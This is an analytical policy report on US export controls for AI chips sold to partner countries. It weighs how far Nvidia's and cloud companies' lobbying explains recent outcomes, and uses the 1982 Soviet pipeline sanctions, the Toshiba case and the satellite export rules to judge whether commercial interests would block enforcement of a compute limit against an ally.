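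The AI OVERWATCH Act mainly covers sales to China and other adversaries. It would give Congress time to review licenses for advanced chips going to those countries and the power to block them, much as Congress can review major arms sales. For partner countries, the act would mainly loosen controls, because the House version included an exemption for trusted American companies, similar to the exemption in the GAIN AI Act.

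David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly sided with the bill's critics in January 2026. They mainly objected that the bill would take decisions on chip sales away from the president. That objection concerns China policy and who controls it, and has no bearing on whether partner countries should be able to buy chips.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment rather than AI chips. It would press allies, especially the Netherlands and Japan, to match US restrictions on selling and servicing that equipment in China. If they did not, the United States would extend its own controls to their companies' products. Toolmakers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan would bear the cost. Nvidia could even gain, since the lack of advanced equipment is a major reason Huawei can't compete abroad.

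Of the three bills, only the Chip Security Act would put a new requirement on AI chips sold to partners. The MATCH Act would restrict what partners sell, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would make it easier for American companies to build in partner countries.

Key committee approval was reported in early December, but the final text of the defense bill was not out by December 5. Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act even though the full Senate had passed it.

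## How much of the outcome lobbying explains

Most of the limits on partner countries that Nvidia or the cloud companies opposed are gone, but that doesn't prove their lobbying was the cause. Press reports credited lobbying in the best-known case, which mainly concerned China. When Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described a "massive lobbying win". Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* also credited lobbying in its headline, but reported that the White House had opposed the act too.

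Lobbying means trying to persuade officials, usually with paid staff. Access means getting to make the case to the people who decide, and influence means changing what they decide. None of these proves the next. Any company that filed a comment on the AI Diffusion Rule after May 7, 2025, was lobbying about a rule the administration already planned to drop. Officials can also hear a company out and do the opposite, or do what it wants for unrelated reasons. A company can also have influence without a meeting. If officials drop an idea because they expect Nvidia to fight it, that would leave almost no evidence.

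### What lobbying reports disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies and lobbying firms file quarterly reports. They give a total rounded to the nearest $10,000, the bills and rules they lobbied on, the agencies they contacted, and each lobbyist's past government posts. They don't have to say how the total divides among issues, whether they were for or against a bill, or which officials they met.

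Nvidia (2026) reported a single lobbying total of $1.29 million for the first quarter of 2026, covering trade, energy, labor, computing and defense issues. Its trade entry lists the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act, the defense bill and changes to the export regulations. Some of these concern China and some concern partner countries, and the report doesn't show how much Nvidia spent on each.

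The report lists five lobbyists, and neither Jensen Huang nor Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, is among them. The law counts people as lobbyists only if they make more than one contact and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying, so a chief executive who occasionally phones the president doesn't qualify.

Nvidia also calculates its total using the tax code's definition of lobbying, which generally excludes contacts with executive branch officials below the top ranks. The total may therefore leave out time its staff spend with BIS's licensing officers.

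### What the companies spent

Nvidia spent little on lobbying until 2025. In the first quarter of 2024 it paid two outside firms $80,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. At that rate, it would spend $640,000 in a year. This is consistent with the finding by Issue One, a group that tracks money in politics, that Nvidia's spending rose nearly eightfold in 2025 to almost $5 million, as summarized in Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*.

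*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares 2025 with 2024 for most of the others.

| Company | From 2024 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | From about $0.6 million to $4.97 million | $2.54 million, January to June |
| AMD | Rose | Steady in the first quarter |
| Google | Rose | $6.5 million or $9.4 million, January to June |
| Microsoft | Fell slightly | $5 million or $5.6 million, January to June |
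| Amazon | Fell slightly | Less than $5.9 million, July to September |
| Oracle | Fell slightly | $2 million, April to June |

The lower figures for Google and Microsoft come from the Financial Times, as summarized in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The higher ones combine Issue One's first-quarter totals, reproduced in the Tech Oversight Project's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*, with the totals in Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. The Financial Times and Issue One may count subsidiaries or outside firms differently. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's $5.9 million was the most any big technology company spent that quarter, so Amazon's figure is an upper limit. Oracle's figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia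 in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

The hyperscalers' lobbying totals are a poor measure of their lobbying on chips because they cover many other issues. In early 2026 Microsoft lobbied mainly on AI in education, tax, digital trade, children's online safety, patents, cloud computing and copyright, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Google's topics included chips, copyright and workforce training. AMD's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter is more specific about chips, listing "AI diffusion and policy", the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act and changes to export control rules, with BIS among the agencies contacted.

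### Why the press figures differ

Press reports in November 2025 put Nvidia's lobbying that year at $3.5 million, while Senator Banks has cited about $5 million. Both figures are right, but they cover different periods. Nvidia's own team reported $4.97 million for the full year, according to *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026). Quiver Quantitative puts the fourth quarter at $1.46 million, which leaves $3.51 million for January to September, the only months for which reports were available in November.

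On December 1, 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Teter had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve sales to China. He did so partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. According to Turner's *Brian Mast* (2026), which retells the CBS report, the association spent $1.8 million in 2025, the most in its history. That and Nvidia's $4.97 million add up to about $6.8 million. Pritchard could not trace the remaining $3.7 million in the filings.

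There are two possible explanations, both of them guesses. The total may include spending from 2026. Adding Nvidia's spending in the first half of that year and six more months of association spending at the 2025 rate would bring it to about $10.2 million. CBS may also have counted some money twice. A company's own total is supposed to include what it pays outside firms, so adding those firms' reports to it inflates the sum. One such firm, BGR Government Affairs, lists Nvidia as a client.

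Other counts have the same problem. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) says that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures for the three companies total only $4.42 million.

| Sum | What it concerned |
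|---|---|
| Nearly $1 million, Nvidia, January to March 2025 | Partly partners: the report names an interim final rule that is apparently the Diffusion Rule |
| $1.9 million, Nvidia, July to September 2025 | Largely China, judging from the bills before Congress, but other issues too |
| $1.29 million, Nvidia, January to March 2026 | China, partners and unrelated issues, with no way to separate them |
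| Nearly $10.5 million, according to CBS News | Described as about China, but probably includes all of Nvidia's 2025 lobbying |

The $1.9 million figure comes from the lobbying tracker Legis1. No published figure measures spending on partner countries alone. The CBS total is best read as an upper limit on what Nvidia and the association spent on China, because Nvidia's share also paid for work on energy policy and the Diffusion Rule.

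### Documented access

The strongest claims about access concern Teter. Turner reports that three sources told CBS he spoke several times a day with top officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The chip association also honored Lutnick at an event in March. A former association official accused Teter of co-opting the group to fight controls on sales to China. Nvidia says that belonging to a trade association, or sitting on its board, does not mean it agrees with the association's positions. That is reasonable in general, but it is a weak answer if an Nvidia executive was directing the lobbying.

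Huang met President Trump and then Republican senators on December 3, 2025 (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). The press reported the same day that the GAIN AI Act had been left out of the defense bill, so the meetings probably came too late to cause its exclusion. They are better evidence about lobbying's influence on the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, because, according to Brown, the executives' aims included limited sales of Nvidia's chips.

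There is less evidence that access played a role in decisions about partner countries. Huang was in the audience when Trump spoke at a Saudi investment forum in Washington on November 19, 2025, the day the Commerce Department approved chip sales to Humain and G42. But the Saudi and Emirati governments had been asking for those chips since at least May, and had offered large investments in return.

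The administration also approached Nvidia. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump phoned Huang twice during his brief absence as chief executive in November 2026, and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. During that same absence, the administration still issued its rule on remote access, which placed restrictions on Nvidia's sales to five partner countries, even though few companies have ever had better access to an administration.

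Nvidia has hired lobbyists who served in administrations of both parties. Of its five in-house lobbyists, one worked in the first Trump White House, another worked at the Treasury during the same administration and later for Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, and a third was an assistant secretary of homeland security under Biden. CBS counted 34 Nvidia lobbyists in all, up from 4 in 2022, so most of them probably work for outside firms such as BGR or The Vogel Group. SEMI, a chip industry association, spent $470,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and one of its lobbyists used to work at BIS (SEMI 2026).

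Some gifts are larger than the lobbying budgets. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, and Microsoft and Alphabet pledged money for the White House ballroom, a priority of Trump's, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The Brockmans' gift was five times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025. Nvidia has since formed a political action committee (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*). None of this money has a documented link to a decision about chips for partner countries.

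Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sold 100 Nvidia shares, worth between $15,001 and $50,000, in July 2026, according to the Clerk of the House of Representatives' *Periodic Transaction Report* (2026). A small sale by one member is no evidence of how Congress treats Nvidia. The Trump family's business ties to the UAE involve much more money, but they connect the president to an Emirati investor, not to an American chip company.

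Nvidia mainly answers its critics by defending its compliance with export rules. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that the company had followed the rules. Senator Warren partly blamed officials, asking why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

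### The money on the other side

The chip disputes have lobbying money on both sides, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, which supported both the Diffusion Rule and the GAIN AI Act, spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, about $1 million more than Nvidia. It listed energy and its dispute with the Pentagon as topics along with export controls, so the share it spent on export controls is as hard to determine as Nvidia's.

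Microsoft and Amazon also backed the GAIN AI Act. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* called this a rare public split with their supplier. The Financial Times figures suggest that Microsoft spends about $10 million a year on lobbying, twice what Nvidia spent in 2025. Nvidia still won, so total lobbying budgets did not decide the result, though Nvidia may have outspent Microsoft on this bill.

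Nvidia also campaigned publicly against the bill, calling it the work of "AI doomers", according to a New York Times report summarized in TipRanks' *Nvidia increases attacks on lawmakers pushing AI restrictions, NYT says*.

### What research on lobbying suggests

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A member of a large group gets the benefit whether or not they help win it, so most don't help.

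Blocking an order for 100,000 chips at $40,000 each would cost Nvidia about $3 billion in gross profit if no one else bought the chips. Nvidia's whole lobbying budget for 2025 was about $5 million, so it would pay for itself if it raised the chance of saving one such order by about 0.17 percentage points. If blocking the order were worth $3 billion to the American public in added security, each person's share would be about $9, too little to prompt most people to write to a senator.

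Olson's theory explains why Nvidia lobbies more than the public does. It is weaker at predicting who wins when concentrated interests oppose each other, as in the GAIN AI Act dispute. Heavy spending is also poor evidence of influence, since a company with this much at stake should spend heavily on lobbying even if lobbying rarely works.

Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki and colleagues tested the link between resources and results in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They took a random sample of 98 issues on which organizations were lobbying in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed the issues for about four years. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Whichever side defended existing policy had a large advantage.

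The GAIN AI Act and the March 2026 draft rule were both proposals to change policy, and both failed. If each had a 60% chance of failing without any special influence, both would fail 36% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because these two were not a random sample, but Nvidia's two wins of this kind are unremarkable. The Diffusion Rule, however, was already law, so its opponents had to get the government to act.

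Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help officials who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafts and arguments. If so, lobbying can affect the result without changing anyone's mind. The seven Republican senators who asked Lutnick to withdraw the Diffusion Rule may already have agreed with Nvidia and still made good use of its arguments.

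### Who prevailed

| Dispute | Buyers affected | What industry wanted | Were the companies united? | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Partners | No caps | Chip and cloud companies, yes; Anthropic supported the caps | Industry and the capped governments |
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | China | Continued sales | No known split among chipmakers | The administration, at first |
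| Gulf licenses, 2025 | Partners | Large sales | No known split among sellers | Industry and the Gulf governments, after delays |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Mainly China | Nvidia wanted it defeated; Microsoft and Amazon wanted it passed | No | Nvidia and the White House |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | China | Permission to sell | No known split among chipmakers | Chipmakers, with conditions |
| Draft worldwide license, March 2026 | Partners | A lighter rule or none | Few public positions | The draft's opponents in the White House |
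| UAE exemption, July 2026 | A partner | Chips without a license for each sale | No known split | The UAE and the companies named in the rule |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Partners, and Chinese customers abroad | Fewer limits on sales | Interests differed, because American buyers were exempt in the five countries | The administration |
| Bills for the 2027 defense act | Both | Varies by bill | Varies by bill | Undecided on December 5, 2026 |

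Industry got most of what it wanted in four of the five partner disputes, but in each of those four, the White House or a foreign government wanted the same thing. When a White House was determined to limit sales to partners, in January 2025 and November 2026, it issued the rule despite industry's opposition.

### Other explanations, and how to test them

Officials may already have agreed with the companies. This is plausible for the Diffusion Rule, since the Trump administration came in opposed to much of Biden's AI policy. Memos from before the companies' first meetings with the new officials would settle the question. Lobbying mattered little if officials were already recommending in those memos that the rule be scrapped, but if they recommended fixing it, as Microsoft proposed, something changed their minds in the following months.

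Dated drafts would also help. BIS gave companies more time to comply with the Diffusion Rule after Oracle attacked a leaked draft, but without the agency's notes it isn't clear that the change was a response to Oracle.

The actions of foreign governments are the best rival explanation for the Gulf decisions. Nvidia wanted to sell in both the UAE and Malaysia, yet in 2026 the administration loosened controls on the UAE and tightened them on Malaysia. Nvidia's lobbying can't easily explain that difference. The UAE had promised huge investments and helped the United States in a war, while investigators suspected that chips were being diverted through Southeast Asia. The American hyperscalers, however, got an exemption in both countries. Their influence could explain this, but so could greater government trust in American companies. Records of who proposed the exemptions would help show which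 explanation is right.

Trade talks with China matter more for the disputes over chip sales to China, but they explain little about sales to Poland or Britain. The White House worried that the GAIN AI Act would interfere with recent deals on chip sales to China. If trade talks drove policy, controls should loosen when talks go well and tighten when they break down, regardless of how much Nvidia spends on lobbying. The White House was also working on stricter measures before the November rule, since its officials gave congressional staff feedback on export control proposals in late October 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*.

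BIS may also have lacked the staff to run a worldwide license system. Microsoft had asked that the Commerce Department get more resources to carry out the Diffusion Rule, which suggests that the workload was a real concern. But BIS drafted another worldwide license requirement in early 2026, and it probably wouldn't have done so if it thought the job was impossible. Staffing plans and estimates of the number of license applications would show how seriously officials took the problem.

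Congress may soon get some of this evidence. Mollman and Feldman report that the Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. His call records would show how often he spoke with Teter. To show influence, the committee would also need the drafts his department was then working on and the advice he was getting from others.

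## Whether commercial interests would block enforcement against an ally

The recent disputes were mostly about whether to limit chip sales to partner countries at all. A different dispute would begin if an ally agreed to a limit on AI and then broke it. Suppose Britain and the United States had agreed on how much AI computing power each could build, and British data centers exceeded the agreed amount. Washington could block further chip sales to Britain, revoke existing licenses, or penalize the companies involved. It would be responding to the size of the buildout, even if no chip had left Britain and no Chinese company had rented one.

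The United States has not yet enforced a limit on AI chip sales against an ally, because no ally has agreed to one. The Diffusion Rule would have capped sales to some allies, such as Poland, without their agreement. The best evidence comes from older disputes in which Washington penalized companies in allied countries or restricted what American companies could sell abroad.

### Why enforcement might fail

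A pessimist could argue that commercial interests would prevent enforcement, using five premises:

1. An ally's buildout relies on American sellers.
2. Enforcing the limit would cost those sellers a lot of money.
3. They would lobby against it.
4. Officials would give way.
5. No coalition on the other side would be strong enough to stop them.

Allies rely on American chip sellers, and Huawei makes too few chips to replace them. This reliance gives Washington leverage over those allies. If an ally could easily buy its chips elsewhere, a US refusal to sell would achieve little, even if no company objected.

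The cost to sellers is less certain. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell the blocked chips in the United States instead, but that would not help a company that had built a data center in Britain to house them.

Companies may also disagree with each other about limits. Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed, and Anthropic supported the Diffusion Rule's caps. But the GAIN AI Act mainly restricted sales to China, and its later versions would have helped American cloud companies build abroad. A limit on an ally would threaten data centers that those companies own or rent there, so they would probably side with Nvidia, as Microsoft and Oracle did in opposing the Diffusion Rule.

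Even if an administration gives way, Congress can override it by writing the restriction into law. Congress can also try to end a restriction that the president wants to keep. It has done both in earlier disputes.

A security shock could create the strong coalition for enforcement that pessimists think is missing. After a scandal, members of Congress who had ignored a technology may compete to restrict it, and a company under suspicion has fewer defenders. The coalition may need to last for years, because enforcing a limit on an ally could take that long.

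The five premises leave out the ally's own government. In 1982 allied governments did more to defeat American enforcement than any American company did.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

In the early 1980s, companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain were supplying equipment for a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration feared the pipeline would make NATO allies dependent on Soviet gas and earn Moscow billions of dollars. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric could not get a license to export $175 million in compressor parts for the pipeline. On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American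 licenses.

*Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a research brief for Congress, describes how the allies responded. Britain used a 1980 law to order four companies to honor their Soviet contracts. Dresser Industries of Dallas told its French subsidiary to stop work, but France ordered the subsidiary to continue, using a 1959 law that let the government requisition a company's services. In August, after a ship left Le Havre with three compressors, the Commerce Department barred the subsidiary and another French company from receiving any American goods, services or technology.

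That severe penalty didn't last. Within days, four senior officials, including the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury, advised Reagan to soften it. British, Italian and West German companies that later broke the ban lost access only to American oil and gas equipment.

American business had opposed the policy for months. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that controls on companies overseas might be illegal and would damage the country's reputation as a reliable supplier. Caterpillar had lost an order for 200 pipelaying machines. Robert Michel, the House Republican leader, represented the company's home district in Illinois, and he broke with Reagan to support a bill to end the sanctions. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Pipeline Vote*, he conceded that Soviet sales were at most one or two percent of Caterpillar's business. A loss that is small for a company can therefore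 have political weight if it falls heavily on one place.

Even so, the bill's supporters narrowly lost. On September 29 the House voted 206 to 203 for a change that would have ended the sanctions only if the president certified that the Soviet Union was not using forced labor on the projects concerned (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 707*, 1982). Hardt and Gold thought the administration was unlikely to find evidence that the projects were free of forced labor.

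Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13. His advisers had discussed the options four days earlier, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1982). Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige argued that keeping some of the controls would penalize American companies while European ones took their business. Vice President George Bush asked about one company's oil equipment and noted that the contracts were worth a lot of money. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to suspend the penalties but hold them in reserve until the allies made firm commitments. Secretary of State George Shultz expected the Soviets to finish the pipeline anyway and did not want the sanctions still in place when they did.

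Reagan said in his radio address that the allies had agreed on stronger measures, so the sanctions were no longer necessary (Reagan Library, 1982). He gave the same reason privately in *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1982), calling the agreement more effective than the sanctions. Senior French officials denied that there was an agreement, according to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. The Soviets finished the pipeline, as a diplomat recalled in an interview for the ADST oral history collection.

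The minutes show that company losses influenced the discussion, but not that they decided it. The companies had been losing business for more than ten months without persuading Reagan to end the sanctions. By November he also had an agreement he could present as a success, and his advisers expected the sanctions to become less effective.

The lasting damage to Caterpillar is hard to attribute to the sanctions. Its share of the Soviet market fell from 85% in 1978 to about 15% in 1984, while its Japanese competitor Komatsu gained, according to the Multinational Monitor (1987). But Michel had already described a reversal of that size in September 1982, when the sanctions were nine months old. Much of the loss must have come before the sanctions, perhaps because Soviet buyers were tired of waiting for American licenses.

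The comparison with AI chips fails in several ways. The allies had never accepted a limit on their pipeline sales, and Washington interfered with contracts they had already signed. An ally that broke its own promise on AI would have a weaker complaint. The Soviet Union could also use European equipment and was starting to build its own turbines, while an ally today could not replace several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. But the dispute shows that a company's local subsidiary may have to obey the ally's government, even if its American parent wants to comply with Washington.

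### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Congress and the administration switched positions in the Toshiba case. Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary, had sold the Soviet Union eight machines for milling submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg was also involved. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, the group through which Western countries coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc. In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports of all Toshiba products for two to five years.

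Hundreds of American electronics companies then asked for leniency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*. Apple bought its laser printer from a Toshiba subsidiary, and other companies needed Toshiba's disk drives or semiconductors. Some kept quiet because they didn't want competitors to know how much they depended on Toshiba. Toshiba itself at first told reporters that the ban would affect few of its American operations, and only later said that those operations faced ruin.

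Toshiba also paid one law firm $4.3 million for a year's work, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions*. A senator put the cost of the whole campaign at more than $9 million. The lawyer in charge said most of the fees paid for an investigation that cleared the parent company and for a strict plan to prevent further illegal exports. Toshiba used that plan to win the Reagan administration's support, so part of its lobbying was offering to do what Washington wanted.

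In the end, Congress banned imports only from the companies more directly involved. Under National Archives' *Executive Order 12661* (1988), Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company could not sell to the United States for three years from December 28, 1988. Toshiba Corporation lost only US government contracts for the same period, with exceptions for defense and other needs. Those contracts were worth about $100 million a year, or roughly 4% of the $2.6 billion in American sales that Toshiba reported for 1986. The share would be 1% if the Los Angeles Times' later sales figure of $10 billion a year is right.

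This is good evidence that American customers can help soften a penalty on a company in an allied country. But the administration also opposed the import ban, arguing that it would make Japan less willing to improve its export controls. Tech Monitor reported that a Commerce Department official told Japanese businessmen that punishing a company in a third country would set a bad precedent. Because the administration, Japan and American electronics companies all opposed the ban, it is impossible to say how much of the result was due to the companies.

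According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, the CIA briefed officials in August 1987 on strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba, the parent company, had itself transferred microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe. Many in the administration wanted to believe Toshiba's denials. Officials pressed the CIA to change its assessment, but the agency refused. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with an ally over AI might likewise dispute the number of chips instead of openly refusing to enforce the limit.

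The threat of a ban was still useful. Japan revised its export controls between May and July 1987, while Congress was considering the harshest penalties. An ally may give way before Washington carries out a threat, so the mild final penalty doesn't mean the effort failed.

A ban on Toshiba's products would have deprived American customers of parts, but refusing AI chips to an ally would leave more for them to buy. They would be more likely to object if the ally could retaliate. South Korea makes much of the memory in advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print their circuits. A limit would probably be easier to enforce against Poland, which has no comparable leverage over the chip industry.

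### Communications satellites

In 1998 Congress imposed a lasting restriction that both industry and the administration opposed. Two years earlier, President Clinton had moved commercial satellite licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department, as industry preferred. Lobbying by the chairman of the satellite maker Hughes had helped persuade him, according to RCR Wireless.

In April 1998 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether the satellite makers Hughes and Loral had broken export laws. The companies had allegedly helped China understand why its rockets were failing, which could also have improved its missiles. Kan (2003) notes in *China*, a report for Congress, that Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. This became part of the scandal, as critics alleged that politics had influenced Clinton's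 decision to let Loral export another satellite to China.

In May the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China. Motorola, Loral, Hughes and other companies lobbied against the ban, according to RCR Wireless' *Satellite Industry Lobbies Congress to Kill Provision in Defense Bill*. House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban but agreed to return satellite licensing to the State Department, which treated satellites as military goods.

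Clinton signed the defense bill in October, though he strongly opposed that change. Kan reports that Clinton's staff then worked with the industry on an executive order that might have kept a role for the Commerce Department. Six committee chairmen warned him not to contradict the law, and by January 1999 the State Department had told Congress that no order was necessary. The new system took effect in March.

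The satellite industry spent years trying to reverse the transfer of satellite export controls out of the Commerce Department. The Satellite Industry Association told members of Congress in 2001 that California companies had lost $1.2 billion in potential revenue. American companies' share of orders for one major type of satellite had fallen from 76% in 1997 to 45% in 2000. A House committee voted in 2001 to return control of most satellite exports to the Commerce Department, but another committee removed the provision and the bill never reached a vote.

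Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, doubts that the satellite export controls did as much damage as industry claimed. The American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, but part of that drop followed the collapse of the telecoms boom. By 2013 the share had reached 69%, while the strict controls still applied.

In a defense act signed in January 2013, Congress allowed the president to relax satellite export controls, and the change took effect in November 2014. By then defense budgets were shrinking and the commercial satellite market was growing. Congress still banned exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, according to the FAA's *Space Export Controls Update* (2014). Keeping the China ban made it easier for members to support looser controls on exports to other countries.

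Congress kept the controls for more than 15 years, which is strong evidence against the premise that officials would always give way. It is weaker evidence about allies, because the scandal concerned help for China's missile program and Congress went easier on allies even in the original law. *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* required Pentagon monitors and other safeguards for launches abroad but exempted launches by NATO members and other major allies. The move to State Department licensing still affected companies that sold to allies, but Congress was not trying to guard against an ally's growing satellite industry.

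An ally that built too many data centers might not cause a comparable scandal, because no company would have helped China and many Americans might see little harm in a friendly country having more computing power. A serious accident involving an AI system in one of those data centers could change that, but enforcement would then begin only after the harm the limit was meant to prevent.

### An ally with 200,000 chips over the limit

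Suppose an ally's data centers have reached an agreed limit, and an American hyperscaler and a local neocloud each order another 100,000 GB300s to use there. When Washington finds out, each company has 25,000 of the chips running and is waiting for 75,000 more.

Epoch AI assumes a price of $40,000 a chip, which makes the whole order worth $8 billion, excluding the rest of the servers and networking. The undelivered chips account for $6 billion of that, equal to about 5% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. Nvidia would make about $4.5 billion in gross profit on them.

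| Share of the refused chips that Nvidia resells at the same price | Gross profit lost |
|---|---|
| All | None |
| 90% | $450 million |
| Half | $2.25 billion |
| None | $4.5 billion |

If Nvidia had already made the chips and could never sell them, it would also lose what they cost to make. But in a shortage, it should be able to sell most of them to other buyers. A $450 million loss would be less than 1% of its net income for the latest quarter.

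BIS would probably have to create a license requirement before it could refuse the remaining chips, because most close allies can now buy without one. The owners of the data centers would have more to lose than Nvidia. At 3 kilowatts a chip, the 150,000 undelivered chips were going to use about 450 megawatts. The hyperscaler might be able to send its chips to Virginia, but it would still have an unfinished or idle site abroad. The neocloud might have no other site. It would have little influence in Washington and would turn to its own government for help.

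If the United States refused to sell an ally more chips, the ally would still have 50,000 above the limit and could keep running the chips it had already received. Similarly, when the Commerce Department penalized Dresser's French subsidiary in 1982, a Dresser executive said the penalty would not affect the pipeline order at all.

Washington could then forbid American companies to supply repairs, spare parts and software updates. The ban would work slowly, as chips failed and software aged. Nvidia would probably fight it harder than the small sums at stake would suggest, because customers everywhere would worry about losing support too. Hospitals and banks using the data centers would also object if security fixes stopped. Washington could act faster against the hyperscaler by ordering it to switch off its own chips. The ally's government might then order the hyperscaler's local subsidiary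 to keep them running, as France did with Dresser's subsidiary.

Fines would be the easiest penalty for other companies to accept, since only the company that broke the law would pay. But they would not remove any chips, and past fines have been small relative to the profit from a large chip sale. In the satellite cases, Lockheed Martin paid $13 million, Loral $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing $32 million. The largest of these is about 0.5% of the $6 billion in gross profit that Nvidia would make on the 200,000-chip order. A much larger fine could deter a seller, but the seller would have more reason to fight it in court. Washington could also fine a company only if the limit were already in American law, because helping an ally break a promise is not in itself illegal.

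The Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened countries that tolerate evasion of its November 2026 rule with import restrictions and temporary export bans on foreign companies. The export bans would resemble the 1982 orders against the French companies. Import restrictions would be more likely to turn American customers against enforcement, as the proposed Toshiba ban did.

### What an exemption for American companies would change

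Washington could reduce the opposition by enforcing the limit only against the local neocloud. This is a realistic possibility because recent measures have often given American companies better terms than foreign ones. The table compares three outcomes. Enforcement against a company means that Washington blocks delivery of any remaining chips and gets the ones already running switched off.

| Outcome | Extra chips still in use | Nvidia sales refused | Main opponents |
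|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 200,000 | None | Supporters of the limit |
| Enforcement with an exemption for American companies | 100,000, or 175,000 if the hyperscaler takes over the refused order | $3 billion, or none | The neocloud and the ally's government |
| Full enforcement | None | $6 billion | Nvidia, both cloud companies and the ally's government |

The exemption would remove the hyperscaler's main reason to lobby and could leave Nvidia's sales unchanged. But it would leave at least half of the extra chips in use. If the hyperscaler took over the refused order and rented the chips to the neocloud's customers, the country would have 175,000 extra chips, all owned by an American company.

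Such an exemption makes less sense in a limit on a country's total computing power than in a rule against smuggling. The ally would also have reason to suspect that the limit was really meant to help American cloud companies, and other governments that signed the agreement might stop complying.

The pipeline dispute had a similar problem. Reagan ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union and then asked Europeans to give up their pipeline contracts. An article in Riddle argues that this weakened the legitimacy of the sanctions, and that American reluctance to bear the costs doomed them. The second claim is too strong, because General Electric and Caterpillar did bear costs and the Soviets had other suppliers. Still, a European government would understandably resent giving up its exports while American farmers kept theirs.

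Partial enforcement is more likely than full enforcement or none. Full enforcement would unite Nvidia, the cloud company and the ally in opposition, while doing nothing would embarrass the officials who negotiated the limit. A penalty with an exemption would let those officials show they had acted without confronting the companies with the most influence in Washington. Lobbying could therefore defeat the purpose of the limit without stopping enforcement altogether.

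### Making a limit harder to abandon

An automatic trigger would take the initial decision away from officials. A law could, for example, stop new chip shipments to a country once its reported computing power passed the limit, until the country complied again. Companies would then have to persuade the government to restart sales, rather than just persuade it not to act. Research on lobbying suggests this would help, because defenders of existing policy usually have the advantage.

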